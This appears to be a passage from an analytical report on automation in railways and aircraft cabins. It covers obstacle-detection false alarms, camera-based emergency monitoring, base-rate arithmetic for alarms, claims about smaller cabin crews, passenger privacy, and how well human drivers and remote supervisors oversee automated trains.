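*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports a simulation in which an AI system read the signals for a train. Without further checks, the train always halted at the first signal that the system wrongly read as a stop, which was safe but kept it from going any further. An obstacle detector that registers people who aren't there would have the same effect.

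Even a very low rate of false alarms per image can cause frequent unnecessary braking. The Dutch stereo camera delivered ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour. If the software raised a false alarm in one image in 100,000 and the train braked each time, it would do so about every three hours. Requiring the software to detect an obstacle in several consecutive images would remove most of these alarms, but a train at 160 kilometres per hour travels 22 metres during a half-second wait.

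Needless braking is also a safety problem. Standing passengers can fall when a train brakes hard, and staff who see false alarms every day may be tempted to switch the system off.

Most of the false alarms in the Dutch trial were caused by people and trains that the system detected correctly but wrongly treated as in danger or in the way. It slowed the train for people who were near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and in curves it reacted to trains on the neighbouring track. *Beyond object identification* (2024) points out that research has mostly focused on detecting and identifying obstacles, while an automated train must also determine whether an object poses a risk and needs a response.

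Drivers constantly judge whether a person near the track is likely to move into the train's path. A track worker who raises a hand has seen the train, while a teenager running towards a closing barrier may not stop. A system that uses a fixed zone of 1.5 metres responds to both in the same way. Maps can help, though they don't show whether someone on a platform is drunk. *AutomatedTrain* assigns objects to zones such as platforms, so that a person waiting there need not trigger the same response as a person between stations.

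### Whether matching a driver is enough

Tagiew and Balaji argue that it is legitimate to base targets for machines on human performance. EU law partly supports them, since an applicant can arguably treat a driver as the existing system with which a new one is compared. Their argument is reasonable because no perception system will be perfect, the public already accepts the risk of trains with drivers, and a machine that performed as well as a driver would leave that risk unchanged.

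If drivers prevent only 12 per cent of collisions, matching that figure is easy. A machine with a poor camera and a quick brake might do so while missing obstacles that any driver would have seen. A machine could also match drivers on average but fail in different conditions. If it did better than drivers at night and worse with children by day, the total would look acceptable despite the greater danger to children. Separate targets for each type of obstacle, speed and visibility would prevent this. The German centre's simulator measurements, which it calls the ATO-Sense data, are a first step towards setting them.

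A software fault also affects every train that runs the software, whereas a driver's moment of inattention affects only one. If the software can't recognise a person lying down, the whole fleet will miss people lying down until someone corrects it. This is a reason to demand more of the machine than of the average driver, at least for obstacles that could derail a passenger train.

Drivers also usually feel or hear a collision, stop, and report it, so that help can reach the victim and other trains can be held back. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* that cameras, lidar and radar can't reliably detect a collision. Without another sensor, a driverless train might run over somebody and continue to the next station.

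Herrmann and colleagues fitted a freight wagon with 42 sensors and rolled it over 60 objects, including animal bones, roof tiles, birch sticks and pieces of steel. A neural network used the wagon's vibration to distinguish these events from normal running with a mean accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Two simpler methods based on thresholds reached 85 and 89 per cent. Objects were hardest to distinguish from railway points, where the wheels also jolt.

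The result is promising, but the wagon rolled at only 5 to 15 kilometres per hour, and the network was trained on few events. If the remaining 0.4 per cent error rate came entirely from false alarms at points, a train that crossed 500 sets of points a day would generate two false collision reports a day. At 160 kilometres per hour the wheels would jolt harder everywhere, and nobody has shown that the method can still detect a collision with a body.

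## How AI is meant to monitor a cabin or a train for emergencies

An unattended vehicle needs equipment to handle emergencies inside it, such as a passenger collapsing, which a camera watching the track can't detect. The process has five steps: sensors record what is happening, software classifies it, an alarm goes off, a person or a program decides what to do, and a person or a machine carries out the decision. Driverless metros already use simple versions of this process, mostly without AI. In aircraft cabins, most of the new sensors and software are still prototypes or proposals, and the crew make most of the decisions and do nearly all the physical work.

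### Sensors in an aircraft cabin

Airliners have long carried automatic devices for a few dangers. Lavatories have smoke detectors, the extinguisher in a lavatory waste bin discharges by itself when the bin gets hot, and oxygen masks drop when the cabin loses pressure. Each device reacts to one physical quantity and needs no AI. Around the seats and overhead bins, airlines rely mainly on people to see or smell a fire.

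Some cabins also have cameras. Sobeck (2025), in *Method and System for Surveillance of a Passenger Cabin of an Aircraft*, an Airbus patent application, explains that crew may have to keep the aisle and at least half the passengers in sight during take-off and landing. Crew at the back of the cabin often sit facing away from the passengers, so a monitor at the galley shows them a live picture. Sobeck proposes sending the picture to smart glasses instead. The glasses would also show which belts were fastened, using switches in the belts, and which seats were occupied, using image recognition. Crew could then stay strapped in during turbulence and still know which passengers were not, which would make their work safer, though the application describes no trial of the system.

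The equipment supplier Diehl has similar plans. Diehl's *For the on-board crew* describes a display that shows which belts, tray tables, backrests and window blinds are not ready for landing. Diehl Aviation's *Boarding* adds sensors that show whether overhead bins are open, closed or overloaded, as part of a system the company calls "visionary". These sensors check whether the cabin is ready for take-off or landing. None measures heat, so the crew would still discover a battery fire in a closed bin by its smoke or smell.

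Cabin equipment has long collected data, but each device worked on its own, according to *When devices learn to talk to each other*, an article from DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre. Airbus installed prototypes of connected seats and a connected galley on an A350 test aircraft (Airbus, 2019). It now plans to offer a "digital backbone" with AI capabilities, sensors and cameras at the end of 2026.

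Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre in California, is studying what AI might do with such a network. Its *Bringing AI to the Cabin* discusses personalised services, meals, retail and entertainment, and describes much of the work as exploratory. It doesn't cover emergency monitoring or report any measurements, but it names two obstacles that would also affect such monitoring: limited computing power on board and unreliable connections to the ground.

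### Sensors, doors and intercoms on a train

Driverless metros generally have cameras in the carriages, smoke or heat detectors, loudspeakers and passenger intercoms, all connected to a control centre. The intercom is the most versatile, because a passenger can use it to report a strange smell, a threat, a heart attack or, as at Yokohama, injuries from a crash. But it doesn't help if the only passenger in the carriage is unconscious, or if a passenger who needs help is afraid to be seen calling for it. Automatic video analysis would be most valuable on these nearly empty trains.

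Train doors usually detect obstructions mechanically or electrically. If something blocks a closing door, the motor works harder or the door takes too long to close, and the controller reopens it. A switch then confirms that the door has closed and locked, and the train normally cannot leave until every door has. A door may still lock with a thin strap caught in it, which is how the dragging accidents in London began.

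Platform doors create a second danger, because a person can get trapped between them and the train. Some metros monitor that gap with light beams or laser scanners, which raise an alarm if anything interrupts the beam and also need no machine learning. Researchers have tried using overhead cameras to detect hazards near train doors, but only while the train is stationary. A camera might detect a coat caught in a door that the switch had registered as shut, if other passengers were not blocking its view.

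### Classifying what the cameras record

A typical video system finds and tracks people, much as a train's obstacle detector does, and then estimates their posture or activity. A further rule or model flags emergencies, such as someone lying on the floor for more than 30 seconds. An error at any stage can cause the system to miss an emergency.

Wermuth, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *PMOF*, tested how well software finds people inside a moving rail vehicle. They put a wide-angle camera in the ceiling of the Monocab, a small experimental German driverless vehicle, and recorded 67 participants travelling in groups of up to four at no more than 20 kilometres per hour. Some participants deliberately fell, fought or covered themselves. The best model found 90.4 per cent of the people in the test images, and 96.4 per cent of its detections were correct.

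These figures probably overstate how well the models perform. Wermuth and colleagues had too few recordings for a separate test set, so they used the same five recordings to choose the best version of each model and to score it. They also labelled whether people were sitting, standing or lying down, but have not yet tested whether software can recognise these postures. The results therefore measure only how well the models find people, which is much easier than recognising that one of them is ill.

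The models also performed poorly in unfamiliar surroundings. One trained only on pictures of offices found 70 per cent of the people in the vehicle, and one trained only on pictures from the vehicle found just 22 per cent of the people in a different set of office pictures. Training on both kinds of picture solved most of the problem. A railway company would still have to test the software in each type of carriage, because software developed for one might not work in another.

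Many surfaces inside cars and trains can cause false detections, as a test on a bus showed. Gorelik, Karrow and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles*, recorded staged fights, vandalism and an armed robbery in a parked German city bus with one or two people on board. They had to discard 14,265 of the 22,740 detections (63 per cent) from one of the four cameras. Across the cameras, most false detections were pictures or symbols of people. The team could mask these out because they stayed in the same place, but that would not work for a photograph on a passenger's bag.

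Recognising a dangerous situation is harder. *Suicide Risk Assessment from AI-powered Video Surveillance* (2026) tested software that looks for signs of suicide risk on metro platforms. The fully automatic version detected 63 per cent of the risk cases and raised false alarms in 9.8 per cent of the others. When people did the detection and tracking by hand, the system found 80 per cent, so the automatic version had evidently missed many cases because it lost track of someone. Even when people also labelled the activities, the system found only 87 per cent.

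Around the 2024 Olympics, the Paris police tried AI video analysis software that was supposed to detect people who had fallen in the street, a simpler task than monitoring a cabin or train for emergencies. According to an official evaluation on Vie publique, the French government's public information site, the software confused fallen people with objects of a similar size. It raised so many false alarms during set-up that the police did not use it in the operational trial.

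Falls are easier to detect in a lift than in an aircraft cabin or a train, because a lift is small and has few occupants. In *Fall Detection in Passenger Elevators using Intelligent Surveillance Camera Systems*, Yozgatlı, Acar and colleagues (2025) report that their software detected 82 per cent of falls and that 85 per cent of its fall alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in everyday use, because falls are far rarer there than in images collected to study them.

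The European project SmaCS built a prototype that uses cameras to check whether airline passengers have stowed their bags for taxi, take-off and landing. According to CORDIS's *Smart Cabin System for cabin readiness COVID Amendment*, the prototype reached technology readiness level 5 in June 2022, which means the team had validated it in a realistic setting but not in service. The team trained it on images from a mock-up and from computer graphics, and the project summary gives no accuracy figure.

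### How many alarms would be real

The rate of medical events can be used to estimate the effect of false alarms. *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (Alves, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers 77,790 events at 84 airlines in 2022 and 2023 in which the crew consulted a doctor on the ground. There was one such event for every 212 flights.

Suppose a camera system detected 82 per cent of these medical events, the share of falls that the lift software found, and raised one false alarm every 20 flights. Both figures are assumptions, since no airline has published figures for such a system. In 21,200 flights there would be 100 medical events. The system would detect 82 of them and raise 1,060 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be real.

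If *p* is the chance of an event on a flight, *s* is the share of events the system detects and *f* is the average number of false alarms per flight, the share of alarms that are real is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*). For half the alarms to be real, a system that detects one event every 259 flights on average could raise only one false alarm over the same number of flights.

Even a limit of one false alarm in 20 flights is demanding. If the system assessed each of 180 passengers once a minute on a two-hour flight, it would make 21,600 assessments per flight, so it could raise only one false alarm in every 432,000 assessments. Sleeping passengers would be a constant problem, because someone who has died quietly under a blanket can look just like someone who is asleep.

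The result also depends heavily on what counts as a medical event. *Approaches to Medical Emergencies on Commercial Flights* cites a year with 3,555 medical events in 131,890 flights. *Characteristics of In-Flight Medical Emergencies on a Commercial Airline in Mainland China* reports only 979, identified by cabin crew, in 3.2 million flights. The table uses the same assumed system for all three rates.

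| Source of the event rate | Flights per event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| *Approaches to Medical Emergencies on Commercial Flights* | 37 | 31% |
| Alves and colleagues | 212 | 7% |
| *Characteristics of In-Flight Medical Emergencies on a Commercial Airline in Mainland China* | 3,269 | 0.5% |

Even the 7 per cent might be tolerable with crew on board, because a crew member would only have to walk over and look at a passenger once every 20 flights for a false alarm. If there were no crew, somebody on the ground would have to decide from video whether to wake the passenger over a loudspeaker, ask a neighbour to check, or divert the aircraft.

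Counting detections would also overstate the benefit. The crew already knew about every event in the study by Alves and colleagues, presumably often because the passenger or a neighbour had called them. If one event in ten would otherwise go unnoticed, fewer than one alarm in 100 would alert the crew to an emergency they would have missed.

### Who decides after an alarm

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used AI on 830 cameras in 48 stations during the Olympics. Staff in a dedicated room checked each alert, looking at neighbouring cameras if they were unsure. If the danger seemed real, they contacted the security control centre, which decided whether to send a team. In a parallel trial at SNCF, the national railway company, software reported someone entering a forbidden tunnel. An operator confirmed it on the live picture and called in railway security staff.

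As with shadow mode on trains, that success gives little indication of how many incidents the software missed, and staff rarely watched the video to count them. The evaluation committee would have liked staff to stage fires, intrusions and abandoned bags to see what the software detected. An airline or railway company could run such tests fairly cheaply before relying on a monitoring system.

On driverless trains, some decisions are already automatic and follow fixed rules. An open door prevents departure, and after a smoke alarm the system can hold the train at a platform or let it continue to the next one. In aircraft, the pilots decide whether to divert, often after the crew have spoken to a doctor on the ground. Alves and colleagues found that 1.7 per cent of medical events led to a diversion, most often for neurological or heart problems. The doctor depends on someone in the cabin to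 take a pulse, ask questions and describe the patient, and a ceiling camera could do only part of this. Sobeck's design also leaves the decision to the crew, and the software only alerts them to a possible emergency.

### Duties that end in a physical act

Detection can save time, but in the most serious cabin emergencies somebody then has to use their hands.

| Emergency | What equipment can do | What someone must still do |
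|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Detect fire outside, indicate usable exits, power a door open | Free a jammed door, keep it clear, push or carry passengers |
| Fire in a bag | Detect smoke, cut power to seat sockets | Find the bag, move passengers, extinguish the fire and cool the battery |
| Cardiac arrest | Raise an alarm, call a doctor | Lay the passenger flat, compress the chest, attach a defibrillator |
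| Violent passenger | Detect a fight, record it, warn the pilots | Separate people and restrain the attacker |

The defibrillators that many airliners carry analyse the heart rhythm and determine whether a shock is needed, a medical decision that once required a trained person. This makes the helper's job easier, but someone still has to bring the device, bare the patient's chest, attach the pads and continue compressions.

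Passengers already help in some emergencies. *Perception, confidence, and willingness to respond to in-flight medical emergencies* cites reports that cabin crew handle only a third of medical events without help from a health professional on board. But a flight may have no doctor or nurse among its passengers, and a volunteer needs someone to fetch the equipment and make room in the aisle, which weakens any argument that volunteers could replace crew. Asking passengers to restrain a violent person or fight a battery fire would be much harder to defend.

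A robot could in principle do physical work. Pobeda, the low-cost airline of Russia's Aeroflot group, put a Unitree G1 humanoid robot called Volodya on a Boeing 737 flight from Ulyanovsk to Moscow. According to View from the Wing's *Aeroflot Tests Humanoid Robot as a Flight Attendant*, it greeted passengers, walked the aisle and used pre-programmed gestures to perform part of the safety demonstration. It had no safety duties, and the human crew worked as normal.

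Pobeda called the flight a technology demonstration, and View from the Wing reports no measurements. According to the blog, this robot cannot reliably stay upright in turbulence. It would have been more useful to test whether a robot could open a jammed door, lift an adult or hold an extinguisher steady in a cabin full of people. The flight tested none of these, so it provides no evidence that a robot could replace any part of a crew member's safety work.

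### Diehl's case for fewer cabin crew

The most direct industry claim about crew numbers came in June 2026 from Florian Maier, chief executive of Diehl Aerospace, a joint venture of Diehl Aviation and Thales. Aviation Week's *Future Digital Backbones May Cut Flight Attendant Need, Diehl Says* (2026) reports his view that a smaller crew "may suffice" on long-haul flights because there would be less work to do, especially on safety. He argued that connected seat belts could replace the walk through the cabin to check that they are fastened, and that passengers could order coffee on their screens. He added that regulators such as EASA would have to be involved.

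Maier gave no measurements, and his company is developing the technology it would sell for this purpose. Diehl Aviation's *ILA 2026 technologies for the next generation of aviation* (2026) describes a digital cabin platform called CANSAS, which the company presented at the Berlin air show that month. However, demonstrating that equipment can exchange data does not show that fewer people can run an evacuation.

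His argument is reasonable for routine work. Checking several hundred belts takes time, and a switch may well detect an open buckle under a blanket that a crew member would miss. But during that check the crew also notice things like a drunk passenger or a child seated away from their parent. The number of crew matters most when several doors need someone at once, and a faster belt check doesn't reduce that need. To justify a smaller crew, Diehl would need evacuation trials and fire drills with fewer crew and its equipment installed.

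IATA, the airlines' trade association, does not seem to expect smaller crews soon. In *How Soon Will AI Revolutionize Our Industry?*, Macaulay (2026), IATA's head of data, writes that growing passenger numbers will require more cabin crew. She lists many uses of AI at airlines, including route planning, maintenance and chatbots, but does not mention monitoring the cabin for emergencies. This is only an opinion in a company-style blog, and more flights could require more crew in total even if each flight carried fewer.

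### Passengers on a stopped train

Remote staff most often have to replace an attendant when a driverless train stops between stations. From the control centre, they can watch and speak to the passengers, and may be able to reset a faulty system or drive the train slowly to a platform. If that fails, they can send another train to push it or send staff to lead the passengers out on foot.

A quick response matters because passengers on a stranded train may get out before help arrives. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, so 150 people in a carriage produce about 15 kilowatts, as much as seven or eight domestic fan heaters. If the ventilation has lost power, the carriage can quickly become unbearable. An early announcement of the reason for the delay and when help will arrive may persuade people to stay. A recorded message can reach every carriage at once, but it cannot answer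 a passenger who asks on the intercom whether the smoke they can smell is dangerous.

Designers of an emergency door release must balance two risks. If the release opens the door immediately, a frightened passenger can step out in front of another train. If the control centre must first give permission, passengers may be trapped in a fire when the connection fails. One compromise is to delay opening by a few seconds so that staff can see what is happening and speak to passengers, but this requires someone to be free to answer.

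Once a door opens, the system should stop trains on the neighbouring track and cut the power to any live rail nearby. A simple electrical link could start both actions without AI, and probably without the delay that occurred at Fort Totten. But cutting the power too early can strand other trains, and a false signal from a damaged door could do the same.

Video analysis could help in an evacuation by counting the people who leave and checking that nobody remains on board. People would still be needed to carry a wheelchair user along a tunnel walkway or calm a crowd at an open door.

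### Smoke, power loss and crash damage

Smoke can block every camera in a compartment at once, so adding cameras helps little. Thermal cameras can image through some smoke, but in a fire they may show hot gas as well as people. Heat and smoke detectors still work in the dark, but they cannot show where a passenger is lying.

Shared power and data cables are another weakness. Maier says that future cabin networks will use "dissimilar redundancy", in which different kinds of equipment do the same job so that one design fault, such as a software error, does not disable all of it. This would not help if all the equipment used a cable that the crash had cut. Equipment with its own battery, like the crew's megaphones at Haneda, would avoid this problem.

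Engineers also have to ensure that the system can distinguish a failed sensor from one that has detected nothing unusual. Usually, each sensor sends a signal at regular intervals, and the system treats a missing signal as a fault. After a crash, dozens of sensors might stop sending signals at once. This would indicate that part of the cabin was damaged, but not whether anyone there was alive.

Sobeck's smart glasses would create a similar risk if designers relied on them to move crew seats to where the crew couldn't see the passengers directly. The crew would have a better view than before as long as the cameras, network and glasses worked. If any of these failed during a bad landing, the crew might have no view of the passengers until they could unstrap and look.

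### Passengers' privacy

Emergency monitoring requires continuously recording people who may be sleeping, feeding a child or reading private messages, and who cannot leave. Wermuth and colleagues had to remove images in which their ceiling camera had captured passengers' phone screens. Their participants had given written consent, which a railway company could hardly collect from everyone who boards.

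A system can detect that someone is lying on the floor without knowing who they are, but some proposals would also identify passengers. Sobeck suggests that the cabin system could do this from booking data, and Diehl Aviation's boarding concept would use face recognition to welcome them. Either might help to find a passenger with a known medical condition, but the same records would show where each person went and what they did during the flight.

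The French data protection authority, CNIL, has noted that more cameras now use software to extract information from their images. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital rights group, complained to CNIL about a trial at SNCF. The software was meant to detect abandoned bags, but the trial also assessed algorithms that tracked the bags' owners. Finding the owner is useful for security but requires following one person from camera to camera.

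Deleting images quickly limits such uses. RATP kept its AI trial images for 24 hours, while its ordinary security system keeps them for at least 72. SNCF kept images in the bag trial for up to 14 days. But short retention also makes missed emergencies harder to discover, because investigators need the recordings. Staged tests with volunteers would partly avoid this conflict. The French Sénat concluded that the results of the Olympic trials were too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the technology.

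## How well people supervise automated trains and take over from them

Most plans for automated trains keep somebody to watch the system or take over when it fails. That person may go for weeks without seeing anything go wrong, then have seconds or minutes to prevent an accident. People tend to be bad at this because their attention drifts when events are rare and their skills fade without practice. If they are called in late, they also have to work out what is happening before they can act.

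### Drivers who mostly watch

On a GoA2 train, the driver mostly monitors the displays and the track. SINTEF (2019), a Norwegian research institute, warned in conference slides that people can get worse at detecting problems after only 20 to 30 minutes of monitoring.

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, trained 40 students to drive a simulated passenger train at one of four levels of automation. A signal failed once in the first 10 minutes and once after more than an hour, and the researchers measured how far away the train was when the student began emergency braking. Students using the autopilot did worst on average. Only that group seemed to get worse with time, although this was just a trend. Students with signals displayed in the cab but no autopilot tended to do better than those driving entirely by hand, so some automation may help drivers notice problems.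 An even split would put only ten students at each level, and the simulator was basic, so the size of these effects among professional drivers is uncertain.

Professionals have a similar problem. In *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The drivers reacted more slowly to critical events when the train controlled its own speed. At 160 kilometres per hour, a train travels another 44 metres with each extra second. The journal's abstract reports no significant effect of experience, so a railway company should not assume that its veteran drivers would avoid the problem.

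Average reaction times can hide the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. A simulator study published by the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) found that the spread of response times to brake and motor failures differed significantly between types of train control.

Drivers may react slowly because they have too little to do. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues asked 29 train drivers and 13 signallers, who set the routes for trains, to rate their workload after simulator sessions. A score of 100 meant the workload each person considered ideal.

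| Task | Mean workload score |
|---|---|
| Signaller, setting routes by hand | 103 |
| Signaller, with automatic route setting | 82 |
| Driver, manual driving with older German train protection | 96 |
| Driver, manual driving with the European Train Control System | 75 |
| Driver, same system with ATO | 66 |

Most of the drop for drivers came with the European system, which displays speed limits in the cab. ATO lowered the score by another 9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The sections with the European system were on high-speed line and the others were on rural line, so the type of line may account for part of the drop. The researchers did not measure anyone's performance. They suspect that the novelty of ATO keeps people alert in experiments. If so, drivers who had used it for years might feel even more underloaded.

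Giving drivers more to do may help. TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* found that drivers on a monotonous route reported less fatigue when a countermeasure raised their workload. However, the simulator could measure reaction times only roughly.

Another approach is to monitor the driver's alertness with sensors. Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, fitted 14 professional drivers with sensors for three automated drives and used a 55-minute memory task to tire them. Of the eight measures they report, only heart-rate variability changed significantly. Even that result is unclear, because the researchers predicted that heart-rate variability would rise with fatigue and reported that it fell, yet described all the changes as in the expected direction. Railway companies can't yet rely on such sensors to tell whether a driver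 is alert.

### The unlisted work of Helsinki's drivers

Removing the driver from the cab can also remove work that nobody had listed. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2011) reports three linked studies of this on the Helsinki Metro, which was then due to become driverless in 2014. The studies used core-task analysis, which starts from what a job has to achieve and examines how workers achieve it. An earlier paper by the Helsinki team, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, describes interviews and observation of drivers at work, followed by a workshop.

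Both papers conclude that the job involves much more than moving the train and working the doors. For example, a list of driving tasks might not include noticing a signalling fault, as the operators near Rosslyn did, or moving passengers away from smoke, as one did at Fort Totten.

Studies of this kind can show that a task exists, but not how often it prevents an injury. They are most useful before automation, because each hidden task must then be reassigned. Helsinki's transport company, Kaupunkiliikenne, still trains metro drivers, though not necessarily because of hidden tasks.

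### Calling a supervisor only when needed

DLR researchers think a remote supervisor could do better than a GoA2 driver. In Naumann and Brandenburger's *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, the supervisor does not watch any one train continuously. When a train reaches the limits of its automation, for example because there are animals on the track, it alerts the supervisor. In Brandenburger and Naumann's *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills* (2018), the supervisor then takes control, drives slowly by sight, hands the train back when the problem is over and records what happened. Between alerts, the supervisor plans, talks to other staff and monitors traffic in the area.

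In *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) had 32 professional drivers work at different grades of automation in a simulator for two hours. Everyone became more tired, but drivers at an intermediate grade reported more fatigue than those at a high grade, who supervised trains remotely and drove them during disruptions. The remote group also reported a higher workload, which may be an advantage if GoA2 drivers have too little to do.

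This is encouraging, but operators who feel less tired don't necessarily rescue a train well. In an essay published by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2022), Brandenburger sums up the DLR findings on workload, fatigue and performance, but gives no performance result for GoA3 because no comparable measure was available. Two hours in a simulator also can't reproduce months in which a train rarely needs help, and the monotony could return under those conditions. Brandenburger's doctoral thesis, *Remote Control of Automation* (2021), examined whether monotony explains why people perform worse when automation fails.

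Brandenburger argues for the remote role on the grounds that automation can handle routine driving cheaply, while unusual faults, bad weather and unruly passengers need human judgement. Automating a response to every such situation would be very expensive. His argument is persuasive for problems that the train can detect. But it assumes that the automation can detect when it needs human help, and in two of the worst failures it did not. The system at Fort Totten treated an occupied section of track as empty, so it would not have alerted a remote operator. At Yokohama, a supervisor would have had about eight seconds to notice that the train was going the wrong way.

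Someone called in late also starts with less information than a driver who has been watching the track. They have to find out where the train is, what the automatic system has already done and whether anyone is in front of the train. There is usually time for this if the train is stationary, but the delay is much riskier if the train is still moving or there is a fire on board.

Automation can also move work from the cab to the control centre. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which drivers and controllers worked together with GoA2 trains. The traffic and network controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures. A railway company that counted only the drivers' hours would miss this extra work.

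### How people judge an AI that misses someone

Supervisors and the people who approve a perception system also have to decide how far to trust it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) studied such judgements in three experiments with 33 laypeople each. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten still images, with one to 15 people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller created the patches by hand to control the AI's apparent mistakes. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on each image and on the whole sequence, then explained their rating in writing.

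The table shows ratings of whole sequences in the first experiment. "On the track" means anywhere a passing train would hit the person.

| What the AI did | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 54 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66 |
| Missed someone hard to see, on the track, under 40 m away | 36 |
| Missed someone hard to see, on the track, over 80 m away | 62 |
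| Missed someone hard to see, off the track, over 80 m away | 82 |

Participants were most forgiving when the missed person was far away and clear of the track. They were also more lenient when the AI missed someone in only two of the ten images. But they penalized every kind of miss, and the AI lost about 25 points even when the person was barely visible.

The person's position made the biggest difference, although Müller had told participants that the AI could only detect people and could not judge danger. Considering danger is sensible, but distance from the train is a poor guide to it. At the braking rate used earlier, 0.7 metres per second squared, a train can stop within 80 metres only below about 38 kilometres per hour, so a faster train has to detect people much further away. Participants were therefore lenient about some of the misses that would matter most on a main line.

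Participants also gave similar ratings whether the AI missed someone in three images or in all ten. In service, a system that detects the person after three images might still brake in time, while one that never does will not brake. In the second experiment, participants rated false alarms 79 and misses 65. They might have been less tolerant of false alarms if they had been riding on a train that kept braking unnecessarily.

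A real supervisor's task would be harder, because Müller's participants first saw every sequence without the red patches and could look for the people unaided. Railway or AI experts might also judge differently. Still, asking people whether an AI "has done a good job" seems a poor way to approve it. Testers should record the distance at which the AI detects each person and compare it with the train's braking distance.

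### An attendant in the cab, staff at stations or a driver at a desk

On the Kashii Line in Fukuoka, Japan, JR Kyushu runs automatic trains with an attendant who sits at the front and can make an emergency stop but needs no driver's licence. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, calls this GoA2.5, a grade that does not exist in the international standard. According to an award citation published by MLIT, commercial service began in March 2024. JR Kyushu based the system on its existing train protection and avoided large investments in trackside equipment.

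The Kashii Line runs on open track. Fukuoka Now's *Automation Test at JR Kyushu Kashii Line* reports 46 level crossings in 25 kilometres, or about one every 540 metres. The attendant watches for obstacles, as a GoA2 driver does, and probably loses attention in the same way. However, the line's 16 stations are less than two kilometres apart on average, and the frequent stops may break up the monotony.

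Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line* reports that the attendant also helps passengers and that the company expects difficulty recruiting drivers. The attendant does not need driver training, but each train still needs somebody in the cab. If the automation fails, a licensed driver may have to come out to move the train.

JR Kyushu plans to extend the system to sections of two main lines by late 2027, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*. The Kashii Line has provided about 65 kilometre-years of experience, which is far too little to reveal rare failures. Driverless metros had accumulated about 17,900 kilometre-years by 2023.

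A metro's mobile staff can each cover several trains, but they need time to reach one. Staff at Yokohama boarded the damaged train within about three minutes because it was at a station. If a train stops 500 metres into a tunnel, walking to it at 4 kilometres per hour takes seven and a half minutes, and someone has to cut the power first. Mobile staff can therefore help after an accident but rarely prevent one.

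Remote driving is still at an early stage on ordinary railways. RemODtrAIn, a German project to drive an ICE 4 remotely in depots, has €17 million in public funding (Dharma, 2025, *Siemens Mobility consortium developing AI-based remote control trains*). The partners plan to test the data link on a regional train in Saxony and the AI obstacle detection in daily service on Berlin's suburban railway. Tests with vehicles are due in 2028, so the project has no evidence yet on how well people drive trains remotely.

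The data link also adds a delay. If the picture and the driver's command together take half a second, a train travels almost 3 metres before it begins to respond at 20 kilometres per hour, and 14 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. Depots are a reasonable starting point because trains move slowly there.

| Backup | Time before the person can act | Trains per person | What the person can do | Main limit |
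|---|---|---|---|---|
| JR Kyushu's attendant | Seconds | One | Watch the track, stop the train, help passengers | Has no licence to drive |
| A metro's mobile staff | Minutes, longer between stations | Several | Free doors, help passengers, move the train if qualified | Usually arrive after the accident |
| Remote supervisor | Seconds if free | Many, but can drive only one at a time | Speak to passengers, diagnose faults, drive | Cannot touch anything on board |

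The times in the table are estimates. Passengers seem to value having someone on board. In a European survey of 519 people, Dressler and colleagues found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly lower acceptance of GoA4, partly because no staff are on board.

### One supervisor and twenty trains

How many trains one remote supervisor can handle depends on how often the trains call and how long each call takes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a supervisor looks after 20 trains, each train calls once every 20 hours on average, and each call takes six minutes.

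The supervisor then receives one call an hour on average and is busy 10 per cent of the time. If the calls are independent, the chance that another arrives before the current one ends is 1 − e^(−*nrh*), where *n* is the number of trains, *r* is the number of calls per train per hour and *h* is the handling time in hours. Here *nrh* is 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the chance is 9.5 per cent. Over an eight-hour shift, there is about an even chance that at least two calls will overlap.

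The table shows how this chance changes with more trains or longer calls.

| Trains per supervisor | 6-minute calls | 15-minute calls | 30-minute calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 20 | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 40 | 18% | 39% | 63% |

Working in pairs helps a great deal. If two supervisors share 40 trains and each call takes six minutes, the chance that both are busy when a new call arrives is only about 2 per cent. This requires no extra staff, because there are still 20 trains per supervisor.

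Sharing a supervisor among trains helps much less when the calls have a common cause. If a power failure stops all 20 trains and the supervisor spends two minutes on each, passengers on the last train wait 38 minutes for someone to speak to them. A recorded announcement could fill some of that time, but the supervisor would still need a way to tell which train had a fire or a medical emergency. A railway company should therefore base its staffing on the worst plausible disruption as well as the average hour.

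A supervisor with enough spare capacity to handle a major failure has very little to do on an ordinary day. The planning and communication tasks in DLR's design could keep them occupied, as long as they can drop those tasks at once when a train needs attention.

### What makes oversight effective

A supervisor needs the authority to act without waiting for permission. At Haneda, a crew member who could not reach the pilots began the evacuation anyway. A remote supervisor who had to ask a manager before stopping a train might stop it too late. In the ERA essay, Brandenburger also warns against making a person legally responsible for actions the technology carries out. That person may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

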